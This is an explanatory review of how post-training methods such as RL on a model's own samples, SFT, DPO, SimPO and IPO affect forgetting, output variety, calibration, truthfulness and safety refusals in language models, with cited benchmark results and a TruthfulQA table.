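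The three-response example shows why training a model on its own samples keeps it close to where it started. Suppose A and B are both correct, and the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training that samples from the model and rewards correct answers can remove C and leave A and B at 0.625 and 0.375, a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from the starting model. SFT on answers from another model that always chooses B would produce an equally accurate model, but its divergence would be 1.20 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully correct model closest to the starting model, even without a penalty for moving away from it.

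In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning left the old peak almost intact in a distribution with one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. But when the new target was far from the starting distribution, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as well.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the Qwen model on science questions with four methods. GRPO and one other method learned from the model's own samples, but only GRPO used wrong answers as well as correct ones. SFT and SimPO learned from fixed answers, and only SimPO used wrong ones. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT, while the two methods that used the model's own samples caused little. The source of the data therefore affected forgetting much more than the use of wrong answers did.

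The experiment used a version of SimPO with no length normalisation and a β of one, so the result may not apply to standard SimPO. It also didn't include DPO, which would probably cause similar forgetting, since the reference model changes only how heavily each update is weighted.

Sampling the pairs once from the starting model is probably not enough to prevent forgetting. Meng and colleagues did this for both instruction-tuned models, and Llama 3 still lost 18 or 19 points on GSM8K with SimPO or DPO. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model also caused severe forgetting, but sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none.

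### Losses that standard tests miss

GSM8K and MMLU cover only part of what a model can do. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) used 28 benchmarks to track knowledge, default behaviour and how well models carry out instructions. They trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data mixed with general data. Relative to its original scores, one Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages.

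Under matched training conditions, forgetting averaged 2.7% for DPO and 12.7% for SFT. Knowledge and reasoning changed little under DPO, but performance in other languages fell by about 9% in the worst cases. This fits the fact that DPO's reference terms cover only the dataset.

When DPO followed SFT, it even reversed some of the damage SFT had done, shrinking Llama's drop in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. If the reference model was the one DPO started from, as is usual, it already had that damage. The reference terms would then have favoured the damaged behaviour, so the recovery must have come from the preference data.

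Under SFT on legal data, however, Gemma 3 models lost 11.3% on knowledge and skills, while Llama models lost 4.3%. Gemma 2's stability under SimPO therefore doesn't mean that Gemma models generally resist forgetting. That stability may depend on the model version, the training method or the data.

Thede and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping models trained with SFT closer to the original. They averaged the trained weights with the original ones, and they used LoRA with fewer trainable weights. With both methods, the models forgot less but also learned less about law. Lowering the learning rate in SimPO has much the same effect.

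Mixing in general data has given less consistent results. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports that none of its preference methods lost much performance on six benchmarks when half of the preference pairs were general. Almost nine tenths of the total loss came from an earlier stage of further pretraining. The paper attributes part of this stability to the general pairs but doesn't measure how much. Thede and colleagues found that replacing legal data with general data reduced some losses and increased others.

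### Variety and calibration

A model can stay accurate while its answers become less varied, and the usual KL penalty does little to prevent this loss of variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers replaced the KL divergence used in DPO with alternatives. Reverse KL, the usual choice, gave the highest accuracy and the least variety, while forward KL gave the most variety but lower accuracy.

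Yang and colleagues found that every method they compared with RoPO, except IPO, made answers significantly less varied. IPO also preserved commonsense knowledge best among the standard methods and had the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score, which suggests that it changed the model less. But IPO lost almost 24 points on GSM8K in one of the runs by Meng and colleagues.

Much of the loss of output variety can happen before preference training begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared models trained in the same three stages and found that they lost variety at different stages. The effect of DPO depended more on the state of the model after SFT than on the DPO data. The paper recommends using SFT data from several different models instead of one or two.

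A drop in variety can be an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the text they should imitate, and that SFT can correct both too much and too little variety. To judge retention, researchers therefore need to know how varied the answers should be, as well as how much the variety changed.

A large target margin in SimPO may also harm calibration, or how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Meng and colleagues suspect this because larger margins flattened the distribution of log-likelihoods, but they left the question to future work.

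### Keeping what should change

Anchoring a model to its starting point preserves its faults along with its skills. Suppose a model repeats a popular misconception 90% of the time and gives the true answer otherwise. If labelers can't tell which answer is true, both get the same reward. The optimum with a KL penalty then keeps the misconception at 90%, while the optimum with an entropy bonus reduces it to 50%. If the true answer's reward is one point higher and β is 1, the misconception falls to 77% with the KL penalty and 27% with the entropy bonus. Actual training may reach neither optimum.

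TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a good score requires moving away from what much human writing contains. These are the results from Meng and colleagues, in percent:

| Method | Mistral, public data | Mistral, instruction-tuned | Llama 3, public data | Llama 3, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 40.4 | 66.8 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 53.1 | 66.7 | 53.5 | 59.0 |
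| SimPO | 50.7 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| ORPO | 47.9 | 66.3 | 56.1 | 54.4 |

SimPO scored higher than DPO on three of the four models, and on both Llama 3 models it scored highest of all nine methods. DPO also improved three models considerably, so its reference terms didn't prevent this kind of change. When Meng and colleagues added the SFT term to SimPO on the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the model regained much of its lost mathematics performance, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 63.9% to 60.5%.

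In safety training, by contrast, developers want to keep the starting model's behaviour, and DPO has a poor record of doing so. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, it sharply reduced refusals even though the pairs favoured refusing. Thede and colleagues saw a smaller drop with legal data, where refusals of unsafe requests fell by 7.1% in Llama models and 1.1% in Qwen models. Replacing the legal data with general data made refusals worse on average across SFT and DPO.

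The evidence for SimPO is less direct. Meng and colleagues note that the method does not explicitly account for safety or honesty and that UltraFeedback mainly rewards helpfulness, but they see SimPO's TruthfulQA scores as a sign of potential for safety training. Those scores are weak evidence that SimPO would preserve refusals, because a model can stop repeating misconceptions and still become more willing to answer dangerous requests.
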